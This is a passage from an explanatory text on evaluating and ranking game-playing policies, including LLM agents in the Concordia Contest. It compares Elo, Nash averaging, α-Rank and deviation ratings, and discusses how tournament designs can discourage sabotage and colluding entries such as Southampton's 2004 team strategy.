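A panel can be small. Axelrod found that an entrant's scores against just five of the others predicted its overall score with an R² of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect fit. Knight and colleagues got 0.957 with the same five in their reproduction, and adding more opponents to the model improved the fit only slightly. Two of the five, TESTER and TRANQUILIZER, probe for weakness. A panel needs members like these because tit for tat and the cooperator get identical scores if every reference policy is nice.

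The five opponents could represent the full field because Axelrod chose them after the full tournament and nobody had designed an entry to beat those five in particular. Once developers know which opponents are on the panel, they can tune a policy to beat them, and a high score may no longer predict how the policy performs against others.

Eleven of the top sixteen policies in the 272-strategy tournament came from automated training, and researchers have used collections of strategies from the same library to train policies specifically to win such tournaments. These policies may be very good, but they had an advantage over Axelrod's entrants, who couldn't practise against the library. To measure how well the policies play against unfamiliar opponents, an evaluator would have to use strategies that played no part in their training.

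Melting Pot, a test suite for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards through trial and error), is built around held-out opponents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate, which is the physical world with its map, objects and rules, with a background population, which is the other agents in that world.

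Developers may train their agents in the substrate but not in the scenario, so at test time the agents play in a familiar world with unfamiliar players. They can't learn during the test. If an agent that did well in training then does badly, the new players are the likely cause, because the substrate hasn't changed. Most of the games have around eight players, and the range is two to sixteen.

The suite later grew to 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios in its second version, according to *marl-jax* (2023), a paper on software for training such agents. It has far more variety than any single tournament described so far, but someone still had to think of every background population.

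### Residents and visitors

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes scenarios by whether the agents under test, called focal players, are in the majority. In resident mode, the focal players outnumber the background players, which usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar individuals are present. In visitor mode, the background players outnumber the focal players, which often tests whether a newcomer can learn and follow the local conventions.

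A small example with a group of five shows how much this matters. Every pair plays the ten-turn Prisoner's Dilemma, and the background players are all cooperators. The figures are average scores per match.

| Policy under test | Its score as one visitor | The four cooperators' score | Its score as four residents | The one cooperator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 50 | 22.5 | 20 | 0 |
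| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The defector beats tit for tat by 20 points as a visitor and loses to it by 10 as a resident. The two cases have the same background policy and differ only in the proportions. An evaluator who ran only visitor tests could recommend a policy that does well because it is rare.

Melting Pot scores a policy by its focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal players alone. In the example, that would be the defector's 50 and 20. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a policy performs with unfamiliar players, but like any individual score, it leaves out the other players' losses.

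### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied this approach to language models. It ran on Concordia, a platform for text-based simulations. Agents acted by writing what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a game master, also run by a language model, decided what happened. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the design and results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

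The contest had five environments:

- **Reality Show:** contestants play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with a discussion before each decision.
- **Pub Coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- **Haggling:** two to four merchants negotiate prices over several rounds of bargaining.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers choose each day whether to strike or earn a wage. A big enough strike puts pressure on the boss to raise everyone's pay.
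- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers on side.

The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it could share with others. This let them use an individual's score as a measure of cooperation. It also made the contest a weaker test of how agents behave when they can gain by exploiting others, although some hidden scenarios included uncooperative players.

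Every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants submitted only the scaffolding, the code around the model that prepares its prompts, keeps its memory and does any calculations. A team therefore couldn't win by paying for a better model. However, the results cover only scaffolds for one small model from 2024, and a scaffold that helps a weak model may not help a stronger one.

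The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. During a two-month development phase, participants could test against public scenarios once a day. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 hidden scenarios, as both residents and visitors, with background players that the teams had not seen. They ranked the agents by Elo, which updates ratings after wins and losses. The top five then went into cross-play with one another and with a baseline called the rational agent.

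| Agent | Elo in hidden scenarios | Rank out of 26 | Elo in cross-play | Rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |

The leader in the hidden scenarios came last in cross-play, below a baseline that had ranked 16th, so stopping after the first stage would have produced a different champion. The leader may have been better suited to playing against the organisers' background players than against other strong entries, much as TIT FOR TWO TATS was better suited to Axelrod's first field than to his second. Chance may also have contributed. Only 26 Elo points separated the top five in the first stage, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that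 Elo is sensitive to noise when differences are small. Their other ways of aggregating the first-stage results put the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth.

Scores were low overall, averaging 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in a scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the rational agent, and most were no better or were worse.

To find the weak spots, the organisers had labelled each environment before the contest with the abilities they thought it would demand. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour (which the paper also calls norm enforcement) were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. A separate model estimated each agent's abilities. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in being more persuasive,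 and weak norm enforcement distinguished the worst.

These labels do not isolate individual skills well. Four of the five environments carry the persuasion label, and only Haggling lacks it, so Haggling being easier could also explain the persuasion result. The only environments labelled for discouraging antisocial behaviour are Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, which differ from the rest in many other ways. According to the paper's introduction, some agents had moderate success at negotiation tasks, yet the negotiation label was also associated with lower scores. The contest provides good evidence that these agents found the scenarios difficult, but weaker evidence about which skill they lacked.

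Smith and colleagues list further limits. The model sometimes produced output unrelated to the task, so a low score may reflect a failure to play at all rather than a failure to cooperate. The fourteen text-only scenarios cover a small part of the situations that agents might meet. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. The researchers suspect that these agents had overfitted to the public scenarios. If so, the low final scores don't measure how well language models could cooperate, though they do show how misleading the public scores would have been on their own.

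## Turning match results into a ranking

After the matches, the evaluator needs a rule for turning the table of scores into a ranking. Axelrod averaged the scores, while the Concordia organisers relied mainly on Elo. Each rule depends on a different assumption about which opponents matter, so the same matches can produce different winners under different rules.

### Average payoff

Write G(i, j) for the score of policy i against policy j. With n policies in the field, the average payoff of policy i is

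r(i) = [G(i, 1) + G(i, 2) + … + G(i, n)] / n.

The average is easy to explain and accounts for the size of each gain or loss. A policy that does at least as well as another against every opponent also gets at least as high an average. But the average gives every entrant equal weight, so the ranking depends on how many copies of each policy are in the field.

In the ten-turn Prisoner's Dilemma, one extra copy of tit for tat was enough to move the defector from first place to last. A clone, or exact copy, of a different policy can do the opposite. These are the averages in the original field and after adding two clones of one policy:

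| Policy | Original field | Two extra tit-for-tat entries | Two extra cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 24.67 | 20.4 | 34.8 |
| Tit for tat | 23 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Cooperator | 20 | 24 | 24 |

All three columns come from the same nine match scores, yet the defector comes last in one and leads by 9 points in another.

Clones can get into a tournament without anyone cheating, for example when several teams build on the same model or one developer enters several versions of an agent. They can also be hard to spot. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that it isn't clear in advance whether two neural-network agents with different parameters are really different. A developer who wanted to cheat could enter several weak policies that its main entry exploits.

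Sensitivity to clones isn't always a fault, though. If three-fifths of the agents a product will meet are cooperators and the rest are split evenly, then 34.8 is the defector's correct expected score. The sensitivity is a problem when the number of copies depends only on who happened to enter. An evaluator who knows the real shares should replace 1/n with them. Usually nobody knows them, and some of the rules below try to do without them.

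### Counting wins

Another option is to ignore the scores and count how many matches each policy wins. This works well for chess, where winning is the point, but badly for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A policy that always defects can't lose a match, because on every turn it either gets 5 points to the other player's 0, or both get 1. Tit for tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments on points, can't win a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent.

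By contrast, the extortioner from the previous section had the lowest average score of the four policies, but based on the long-run scores in that section's table, it would tie with the defector for first place if the policies were ranked by wins.

### Elo and the problem of cycles

Elo is a more refined way of counting wins, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives a predicted probability that player i beats player j:

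p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400)).

Equal ratings predict an even match, and a lead of 400 points predicts odds of ten to one. After each match, the player's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. If K is 32 and two players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A favourite gains less for winning because its prediction was already closer to 1.

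Unlike a plain count, Elo accounts for opponents' strength and doesn't need every pair to play. The difference between two ratings also gives the expected win rate. In the Concordia Contest's hidden scenarios, for instance, first and fifth place were 26 points apart, so the leader would be expected to beat the fifth-placed agent only 54% of the time.

The Elo formula assumes that a single number can describe each player's skill. If A beats B at odds of three to one and B beats C at two to one, Elo must predict that A beats C at six to one. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no set of ratings can fit the results.

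Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, with enough matches, Elo ratings settle at values where each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Rock, paper and scissors each win one pairing and lose the other, so they all end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance in every pairing, although the winner of each is certain. More matches wouldn't help, because the predicted and actual totals already match.

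The same thing happens with real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked closely at three Go programs, out of eight, that form a cycle: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network. The value-network version beat the policy-network version in 70% of games. The policy-network version won every game against Zen, but Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

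The researchers' multidimensional Elo gives each player a few extra numbers to describe how it fares in cycles, and it picked the right favourite in all three. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate multidimensional Elo by adding copies of agents.

Ordinary Elo has that weakness too. Suppose the stronger choice in each rock-paper-scissors pairing wins 99% of the time, and someone enters a second copy of scissors. By the condition above, rock's rating settles about 90 points above scissors and paper's about 90 below. Rock looks like the best choice only because it has an extra copy of scissors to beat.

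### The metagame and Nash averaging

Game theory offers a way to weight opponents that doesn't depend on how many copies of each are in the tournament. It treats the choice of a policy as a move in a larger game, called the metagame. Each user picks a policy, the policies play a match, and each user receives their own policy's score, so the table of match scores is the metagame's payoff table. An opponent's weight depends on how much reason users have to choose it.

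Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to wins and losses:

1. Convert each pair's win probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 for an even match, positive for the favourite and negative for the underdog.
2. Set up a metagame between two imaginary users. Each chooses a policy, or a random mix of policies, and receives its log-odds of beating the other's choice.
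3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this metagame. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly, which is known as the maximum-entropy equilibrium.
4. Rate each policy by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

Under Nash averaging, adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change the ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each choice a weight of 1/3, and each gets a rating of 0. If a second scissors is added, the two copies get a weight of 1/6 each. Scissors still has a total weight of 1/3, so every rating stays at 0.

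*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that when a method ignores copies of a task, evaluators can no longer give an important task more weight. The equilibrium may also depend on only a few tasks, no matter how much data there is.

The objection applies to a striking result in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, which compared 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. Nash averaging ranked the human baseline equal to the best programs, and the researchers suggested that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari. That conclusion depends on accepting the weights the equilibrium gave each game. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with those weights, and that the method is only as good as the agents and tasks it starts from.

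A small change in results can also make the ratings jump. In an example based on theirs, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If A has the tiny edge, it beats both others, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. C stays close to 0, but B falls to −1.5. A few games between A and C can therefore decide whether B ties for first or comes clearly last, even though B played in none of them.

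These jumps also limit the protection against clones. The proof covers only exact copies, but a real tournament is more likely to contain near-copies with slightly different results.

### Games where both sides can gain or lose

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, and Elo likewise treats one player's win as the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, so an evaluator has to convert its scores to a zero-sum form before using either method.

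The obvious way to do this for Nash averaging is to replace each pair of scores with the difference between them. The defector gets +50 against the cooperator and +5 against tit for tat, while the cooperator and tit for tat get 0 against each other. The equilibrium puts all its weight on the defector, so the ratings are 0 for the defector, −5 for tit for tat and −50 for the cooperator.

The conversion discards the most important difference in the table, which is in the players' combined score. Two tit-for-tat players finish on 30 each and two defectors on 10 each, but both matches have a margin of 0, and Elo would record both as draws. Under either rule, a field in which everyone cooperates looks the same as one in which everyone defects. The conversion doesn't discard this information in a zero-sum game, because the combined score is the same in every match.

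One could avoid the conversion by finding an equilibrium of the original metagame, but it has more than one. Both users choosing the defector is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing tit for tat, because in either case neither user gains by switching alone.

The ranking depends on which of these equilibria supplies the opponent:

| Policy | Score when the other user has chosen the defector | Score when the other user has chosen tit for tat |
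|---|---|---|
| Defector | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | 30 |
| Cooperator | 0 | 30 |

Choosing among equilibria is less of a problem in two-player zero-sum games, because all equilibria give each player the same payoff and the maximum-entropy rule picks one of them. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives this selection problem as one of two reasons Nash-based ratings don't apply more widely. The other is that finding an equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation in larger games. α-Rank and deviation ratings are designed to avoid both problems.

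### α-Rank

α-Rank replaces the equilibrium with a simulated process of imitation. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, start with a population of m individuals who all use the same policy. One individual switches to another policy at random. Individuals then compare payoffs in pairs and sometimes copy each other, with a higher chance of copying whoever is doing better. Eventually the new policy either takes over the population or dies out. The probability that it takes over is

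ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where Δ is the newcomer's payoff minus the resident's, and α controls how strongly individuals respond to the difference. When the payoffs are equal, ρ is 1/m. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer with a 5-point advantage takes over 39% of the time and an equally good one 2% of the time. A newcomer with a 5-point disadvantage almost never succeeds.

The ranking takes four steps:

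1. Build the metagame's payoff table from match results.
2. Use the formula to find how often each policy would displace each of the others.
3. Calculate what share of the time the population spends on each policy in the long run. This share is the policy's score.
4. Repeat with larger values of α until the ranking stops changing.

α-Rank can handle cycles because the population it models doesn't have to settle on one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the population keeps moving from one choice to the next and spends a third of its time on each. α-Rank also works with many players and with games that aren't zero-sum, and it is practical to compute.

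α-Rank is still sensitive to clones. When a second scissors is added to rock-paper-scissors, random newcomers are scissors twice as often, so scissors displaces paper sooner. With a large α, rock's share becomes 40%, and paper and the two copies of scissors get 20% each.

α-Rank can also undervalue cooperation, depending on the version. For symmetric two-player games, Omidshafiei and colleagues describe a version with a single population, which compares the two players' scores from the same match. The defector beats tit for tat 14 to 9, so it takes over a population of tit-for-tat players, even though they were scoring 30 with one another. On the three-policy table, the defector's share of the time approaches 100% as α grows.

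The more general version has a separate population for each player in the match. A defector facing tit for tat then has to compete with tit-for-tat players, who would score 30 points against it, so defectors can't take over directly. The populations still end up spending nearly all of their time defecting. Cooperators do as well as tit for tat when everyone is cooperating, so they can spread by chance, and defectors then exploit them.

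Removing the cooperator from the field closes that route, and this version then assigns nearly all of the time to tit for tat. A tit-for-tat newcomer among defectors scores only 1 point less than they do, while a defector among tit-for-tat players scores 16 points less than they do, so tit for tat is much harder to displace. Including or removing the entrant with the lowest average payoff therefore determines which of the other two wins. *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes a software library for game research that supports both versions, so anyone reporting an α-Rank result should say which one they used.

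### Deviation ratings

Deviation ratings are unaffected by cloned strategies and work with any number of players and any payoffs. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases them on a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash equilibrium.

Imagine an adviser who draws a pair of policies at random from a known distribution and recommends one to each user. The users must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither user would do better on average by always choosing some fixed policy instead. The deviation gain of policy i measures the temptation to do so:

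δ(i) = (average score from always using i) − (average score from following the advice).

At an equilibrium no deviation gain is above 0. There are usually many such equilibria, and the method searches for the most stable one:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as low as possible.
2. Fix the rating of every policy whose gain can't go any lower at that value.
3. Repeat for the remaining policies, keeping the fixed ratings as they are, until every policy has one.

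A rating is therefore 0 or below, and a policy rated close to 0 is nearly as good as following the advice. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves quickly.

On the three-policy table, the best distribution pairs a defector with a cooperator about 60% of the time and two tit-for-tat players the other 40%. Following the advice earns 26.98 points on average. Always using the defector or tit for tat earns 23.66, and always using the cooperator earns 20.94. Each policy's ranking score is its average minus 26.98, so the defector and tit for tat tie at −3.32 and the cooperator comes last at −6.04.

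Adding clones leaves these ratings unchanged. A copy gives users no new option, so the possible deviation gains stay the same. Ratings from other rules based on this kind of equilibrium can change, because those rules pick one equilibrium out of many and a clone can affect which one. Marris and colleagues select the gains directly, so it doesn't matter if several equilibria produce them. For the same reason, their ratings don't change when someone enters a random mixture of existing policies.

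The tie between the defector and tit for tat is hard to interpret because it depends on an adviser who often recommends the cooperator to one user and the defector, which exploits it, to the other. A user who was told to choose the cooperator would know that the opponent was a defector and would want to switch. The arrangement is stable only because users commit to the advice before hearing it. That makes sense as a mathematical way to weight opponents, but it's a poor description of how people choose AI agents.

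Marris and colleagues found some evidence that deviation ratings are useful in practice. They simulated a development process with eight policies per player, repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with random new ones. In a simple form of poker, selecting by average payoff and selecting by deviation rating both brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a negotiation game that wasn't zero-sum, only selecting by deviation rating did. However, average payoffs changed by about the same amount under both rules, so the policies became harder to exploit without earning more. The simulations also covered only two small games, which limits how far the results generalise.

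The researchers also rated language models on 18 sets of tasks, using 2024 data from the LiveBench benchmark. Four models from four companies tied for first place because each was especially good at something different. A tie is reasonable when the choice of model depends on the task. On the same data, average payoff and Elo ratings were almost identical to each other.

### What to publish

The choice of rule changes the result even in the two small examples used here:

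| Rule | Three-policy table | Rock-paper-scissors with a second scissors | Immune to exact clones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | Defector, then tit for tat, then cooperator | Rock first, paper last | No |
| Wins | Defector first, others tied | Rock first, others tied | No |
| Elo | Defector first, others tied | Rock first, paper last | No |
| Nash averaging | Defector, then tit for tat, then cooperator (using margins) | All tied | Yes |
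| α-Rank | Defector takes nearly all the time | Rock first, others tied | No |
| Deviation ratings | Defector and tit for tat tied, cooperator last | All tied | Yes |

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is the full matrix of pairwise payoffs, including self-play and the number of matches behind each figure. Readers can use it to rank the strategies under a different rule or for a different population. They can't do this from a ranking alone, because the scores can't be recovered from it. For example, a reader who expects to meet 60% tit-for-tat players, 30% cooperators and 10% defectors can use the matrix to calculate that tit for tat would score 27.9 and the defector 24.4. Readers can also look for near-clones, strategies that score almost the same as each other against every opponent.

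The payoffs and the final ranks both need uncertainty intervals. A simple method is to resample the matches within each pairing, recalculate the whole ranking, and repeat a few thousand times. The evaluator can then report how often each entrant came first. These intervals matter most for ranking rules based on equilibria, because a small change in one pairing's results can change the rank of an entrant that wasn't in that pairing. Deviation ratings share this weakness, since in two-player zero-sum games they match Nash averaging apart from a constant.

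Ranking closely matched agents takes many matches. A 26-point Elo lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. At that rate, it would normally take about 700 independent matches for a 95% interval to exclude 50%. Tewolde and colleagues played each combination in their benchmark three times and rely on combined results because individual ones may not be statistically significant.

Resampling the matches shows how much the ranking depends on luck, but not how much it depends on which strategies entered. Recomputing the ranking with each entrant left out in turn tests this and needs no new matches. Without the cooperator, tit for tat averages 19.5 and the defector 12, so the defector's first place in the original table depends on the cooperator having entered.

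Finally, an evaluator should report at least two rules that weight opponents differently. Average payoff and Elo are a poor pair because both give more weight to whatever is common in the field, so their close agreement on LiveBench did not independently confirm either ranking. Average payoff and deviation ratings are a better pair for mixed-motive games. Tewolde and colleagues report both, along with each model's payoff after the population has adapted, and have released code for calculating deviation ratings. For the three policies, the two rules give different answers about whether the defector is ahead of tit for tat, so a report should include both results.

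## Keeping the ranking from rewarding harm to rivals

A published ranking affects which policies people enter. If developers earn prize money or attention for ranking high, a policy can help its developer by lowering a rival's score as well as by raising its own.

Suppose that late in a tournament X has 300 points and Y has 310, and X gets the chance to give up 1 point to make Y lose 100. If the organiser pays a dollar a point, X should decline, because the attack costs a dollar and earns nothing. If the organiser pays only for first place, X should attack, which wins the tournament 299 to 210 but lowers the two players' combined score by 101 points.

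X could give up far more than 1 point and still win. If X gave up 89 points, it would win by 211 to 210, and the joint loss would be 189. If Y has the same 1-point option, it needs to use it too, or X's attack wins. When both attack, Y wins by 209 to 199. The order is the same as if neither had attacked, but together they have lost 202 points. This can happen even when the ranking uses average payoff. Average payoff doesn't count opponents' points against an entrant, but the prize still depends on whose average is higher.

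Economists define sabotage as an act that damages a rival's chances in a contest at some loss to the saboteur. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews the evidence that people do this. Field data are scarce because few people record sabotage, but laboratory experiments and studies of sport have found it. In a survey of Australian employees, people helped one another less when their pay depended on relative performance. Most sabotage targets the most able contestant, and the prospect of it can keep the best people from entering, which is a serious problem for a tournament meant to find the best policy. This evidence is about people, but it may also apply to tournaments between programs, because people design the programs and collect the prizes.

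Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive to harm rivals. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld calls this the most principled scheme but considers it impractical. Much of the reward is prestige, which organisers can't hand out in proportion to points. A cash scheme would also pay people just for entering, and charging an entry fee to offset this might bring the contest under gambling law.

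### Playing across groups and ranking within them

Oesterheld's alternative keeps the ranking but changes who plays whom:

1. Split the entrants at random into Group A and Group B.
2. Have every entrant in Group A play every entrant in Group B, with no matches inside either group.
3. Rank Group A's entrants only against one another, by their scores against Group B, and do the same for Group B. This gives two rankings and two winners.

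If X is in Group A, its rank depends on its own score and those of the other members of Group A. X never plays them, so it can't lower their scores. If Y is in Group B, X loses a point by attacking Y and doesn't improve its rank.

The split removes the reward for harming a rival, but not for exploiting an opponent, since a defector still earns 5 points a turn from a cooperator. The design also assumes that policies don't remember earlier matches. If the agents in Group B do, X could still gain by provoking them into defecting against the rest of Group A.

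The main drawback of splitting the field is that each entrant meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, a full round-robin gives each of them 39 opponents. Oesterheld says a split leaves 19, but with two groups of 20, each entrant would face the 20 in the other group. If the opponents are a random sample of possible policies, the sampling error of an entrant's average score rises by about 40%. This matters less in a large field, but the incentive to harm rivals tends to be strongest in small fields.

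An organiser could recover some of the lost information by running several random splits and awarding a separate prize in each. Each entrant would then face more of the other entrants, and harming an opponent still wouldn't help anyone win a prize. The incentive to harm opponents would return if someone combined the results into one overall ranking.

Outsiders might rank all the entrants together even if the organiser splits them into two groups only once. They can run the full round-robin and announce a different winner if the organiser publishes the programs, or merge the two lists if only the scores are published. A merged list is unreliable in a small contest because the two groups faced different opponents, but the comparison becomes fairer as the field grows. If people start to care about the unofficial ranking, entrants again have a reason to harm their opponents.

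Oesterheld replies that often nobody will bother to publicise an alternative ranking, and that organisers can make the tournament hard to reproduce. They can also publish only how far each program finished behind its group's winner. This protection is weaker if the two groups contain similar programs. If always-defect programs finish 120 points behind the winner in Group A and 90 behind in Group B, a reader can guess that Group A's winner scored about 30 points more than Group B's.

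Publishing only the ranking would hide the scores completely, but readers couldn't tell a close second from a distant one, and the evaluator couldn't publish the full payoff matrix. An evaluator who selects existing policies and offers no prize has less reason to worry about spite and should usually publish the matrix. The case for withholding it is stronger in an open contest with a valuable prize.

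### Gambling on first place

Prizes for the top places also favour policies with highly variable scores. Suppose the best rival always scores 90. A safe policy always scores 89, while a risky one scores 100 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The risky policy averages only 10 points, but a developer who cares only about first place should enter it, because it has a 10% chance of winning and the safe policy has none.

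Extra matches help if the luck in each one is independent. Over 20 such matches, the gamble has almost no chance of averaging more than 90. But they don't help if the result depends on one guess about the field, such as that most opponents will forgive an unprovoked defection. To expose that gamble, the evaluator would have to test the policy in several different fields.

Awarding prizes for more places increases the reward for consistently good scores and may also reduce the damage from sabotage. Hsueh's *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds, in a theoretical model, that multiple prizes can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants, making it easier for the strongest to win. Publishing only the ranking, without the scores, would probably encourage risky strategies, because a close second would get less credit.

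### Entries that sacrifice themselves

A team with several entries can use most of them to help one win. This happened in 2004, when organisers recreated Axelrod's tournament for its twentieth anniversary and let each team enter more than one program. The University of Southampton (2004), whose team won, announced a solution that let agents "collude, rather than compete".

The contest had 223 entries. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a news report from the time, gives Southampton's share as 60 programs, but the team's own paper gives 112, in four teams of 28. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how each team worked. One program was the leader and the others were ordinary members:

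1. The programs couldn't communicate outside the game, so each began a match by playing a fixed sequence of moves that its teammates would recognise.
2. When an ordinary member recognised the leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected.
3. When two ordinary members recognised each other, both cooperated.
4. Against anyone else, an ordinary member always defected, while the winning leader played tit for tat.

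In a 200-turn match with seven opening moves, the leader could earn 5 points on each of the remaining 193 turns, or 965 points, compared with 600 for constant mutual cooperation. The other members also lowered the scores of the leader's rivals by defecting against them.

One league of the tournament included random errors in the moves, which could spoil the recognition signal. If each move has a 10% chance of going wrong, two players both complete a seven-move sequence without an error only 23% of the time. In 2004, the Southampton team used an error-correcting code that let the receiver recover the signal despite one wrong move in each seven-move sequence, which raised the recognition rate to 72%.

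Southampton took the top three places, as *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) also reports. In the league without errors, its best entry scored 117,057, compared with 100,611 for the best entry from outside the team. These figures come from *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* by Slany and Kienreich, who had entered their own colluding programs.

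A team can win with much less than half the field. Rogers and colleagues tested theirs against 18 standard policies, with a 10% error rate and a longer code. A leader with two helpers won 86% of the tournaments, and a leader with four helpers won 96%. Without helpers, tit for tat came sixth among the 18. Gradual, the strongest policy outside the team, averaged 2.410 points a turn before the team joined and 2.218 against the five-member team.

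Slany and Kienreich calculate how many helpers a leader needs to beat a better player. Suppose the field has 100 entrants, and against ordinary opponents the better player averages 3 points a turn and the leader 2.8. If the helpers let the leader exploit them but treat everyone else well, the leader needs ten. If they also defect against everyone else, which lowers the better player's score but doesn't raise the leader's, it needs five. With those five helpers, the leader averages 2.91 points and the better player 2.90.

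### Rules against colluding entries

Limiting the number of entries helps only if the limit is very low. The 2005 tournament allowed 20 entries per institution, and more teams colluded because they had seen collusion work. Slany and Kienreich's leader won the error-free league with 20 helpers, and Southampton won the league with errors.

Organisers can also eliminate low scorers to try to remove the helpers. Rogers and colleagues found that this works poorly when moves can go wrong. Their helpers scored well because they kept cooperating with one another while errors disrupted cooperation between other players. The table shows how often a member of their team won under each format.

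| Format | Leader and one helper | Leader and four helpers |
|---|---|---|
| One round-robin | 48% | 96% |
| High scorers multiply between rounds | 61% | 94% |
| Lowest total score so far drops out each round | 77% | 100% |
| Lowest score in the latest round drops out | 46% | 55% |

The last format limited the larger team the most, but the researchers attribute this to the added luck of judging entrants on a single round.

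Ranking teams by their average score would discourage sacrifices in which the helpers lose more points than the leader gains. It might not stop collusion, though. In the same tests with errors, the five-member team averaged 2.349 points, more than the best outsider's 2.218.

A random split into two groups doesn't solve the problem either, because helpers in Group B can still feed a leader in Group A and hurt the leader's rivals there. Putting all of a team's entries in the same group would prevent both, because the helpers would never meet the leader and could harm only entrants ranked in the other group.

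That rule works only if the organisers know who submitted each program. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich also entered colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate typing errors in the email, and the organisers apparently didn't notice. A rule of one entry per team would have the same weakness, so checking identities is at least as important as setting a limit.

Detecting collusion from the moves is harder. In a 2005 league that allowed one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected two low-scoring programs of helping the winner. They later decided that this was probably a coincidence, partly because the programs had also cooperated with Slany and Kienreich's own honest entry while it defected. They also prove that, under a simplified definition of collusion, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they collude. The proof matters less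 for matches of limited length, which an organiser can run and inspect, but it is still hard to tell deliberate help from bad play.

### When harming rivals pays

Whether harm pays depends on its price and on the number of opponents. Suppose a policy can pay c points in each match to cost its opponent h points, and nobody retaliates. In a round-robin with n entrants, attacking everyone costs it c(n − 1) points, while each rival loses h. The policy gains ground on every rival if

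h > c(n − 1).

If each attack takes 1 point from the attacker and 100 from its target, attacking every rival improves the attacker's relative score in any field of up to 100 entrants. If attacks take nothing from the attacker, this is true in a field of any size.

The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma offers few such chances to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. A player that turns lasting mutual cooperation into lasting mutual defection gives up 2 points a turn to take 2 from the opponent. With more than two entrants, the player falls behind everyone it isn't currently playing. Oesterheld guesses that spite has been fairly unimportant in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments for this reason, but expects that more complex games will let players hurt opponents while giving up less themselves.

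Attacking only one rival takes fewer resources, but in a large field it usually achieves little, because the attacker supplies all the resources while everyone else competing with the victim shares the benefit. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of competition between lobbyists, concludes that sabotage is therefore a "small number" phenomenon.

A large field offers much less protection if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning, because each then gains from any attack that lowers the other's score more than its own. The two have to recognise each other, but Southampton's programs did that with a few opening moves.

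## Defining a measure of joint harm

An organiser who removes the reward for harming rivals must still measure how much harm the entrants do. Average scores can hide this harm, because many good results can offset a few disasters.

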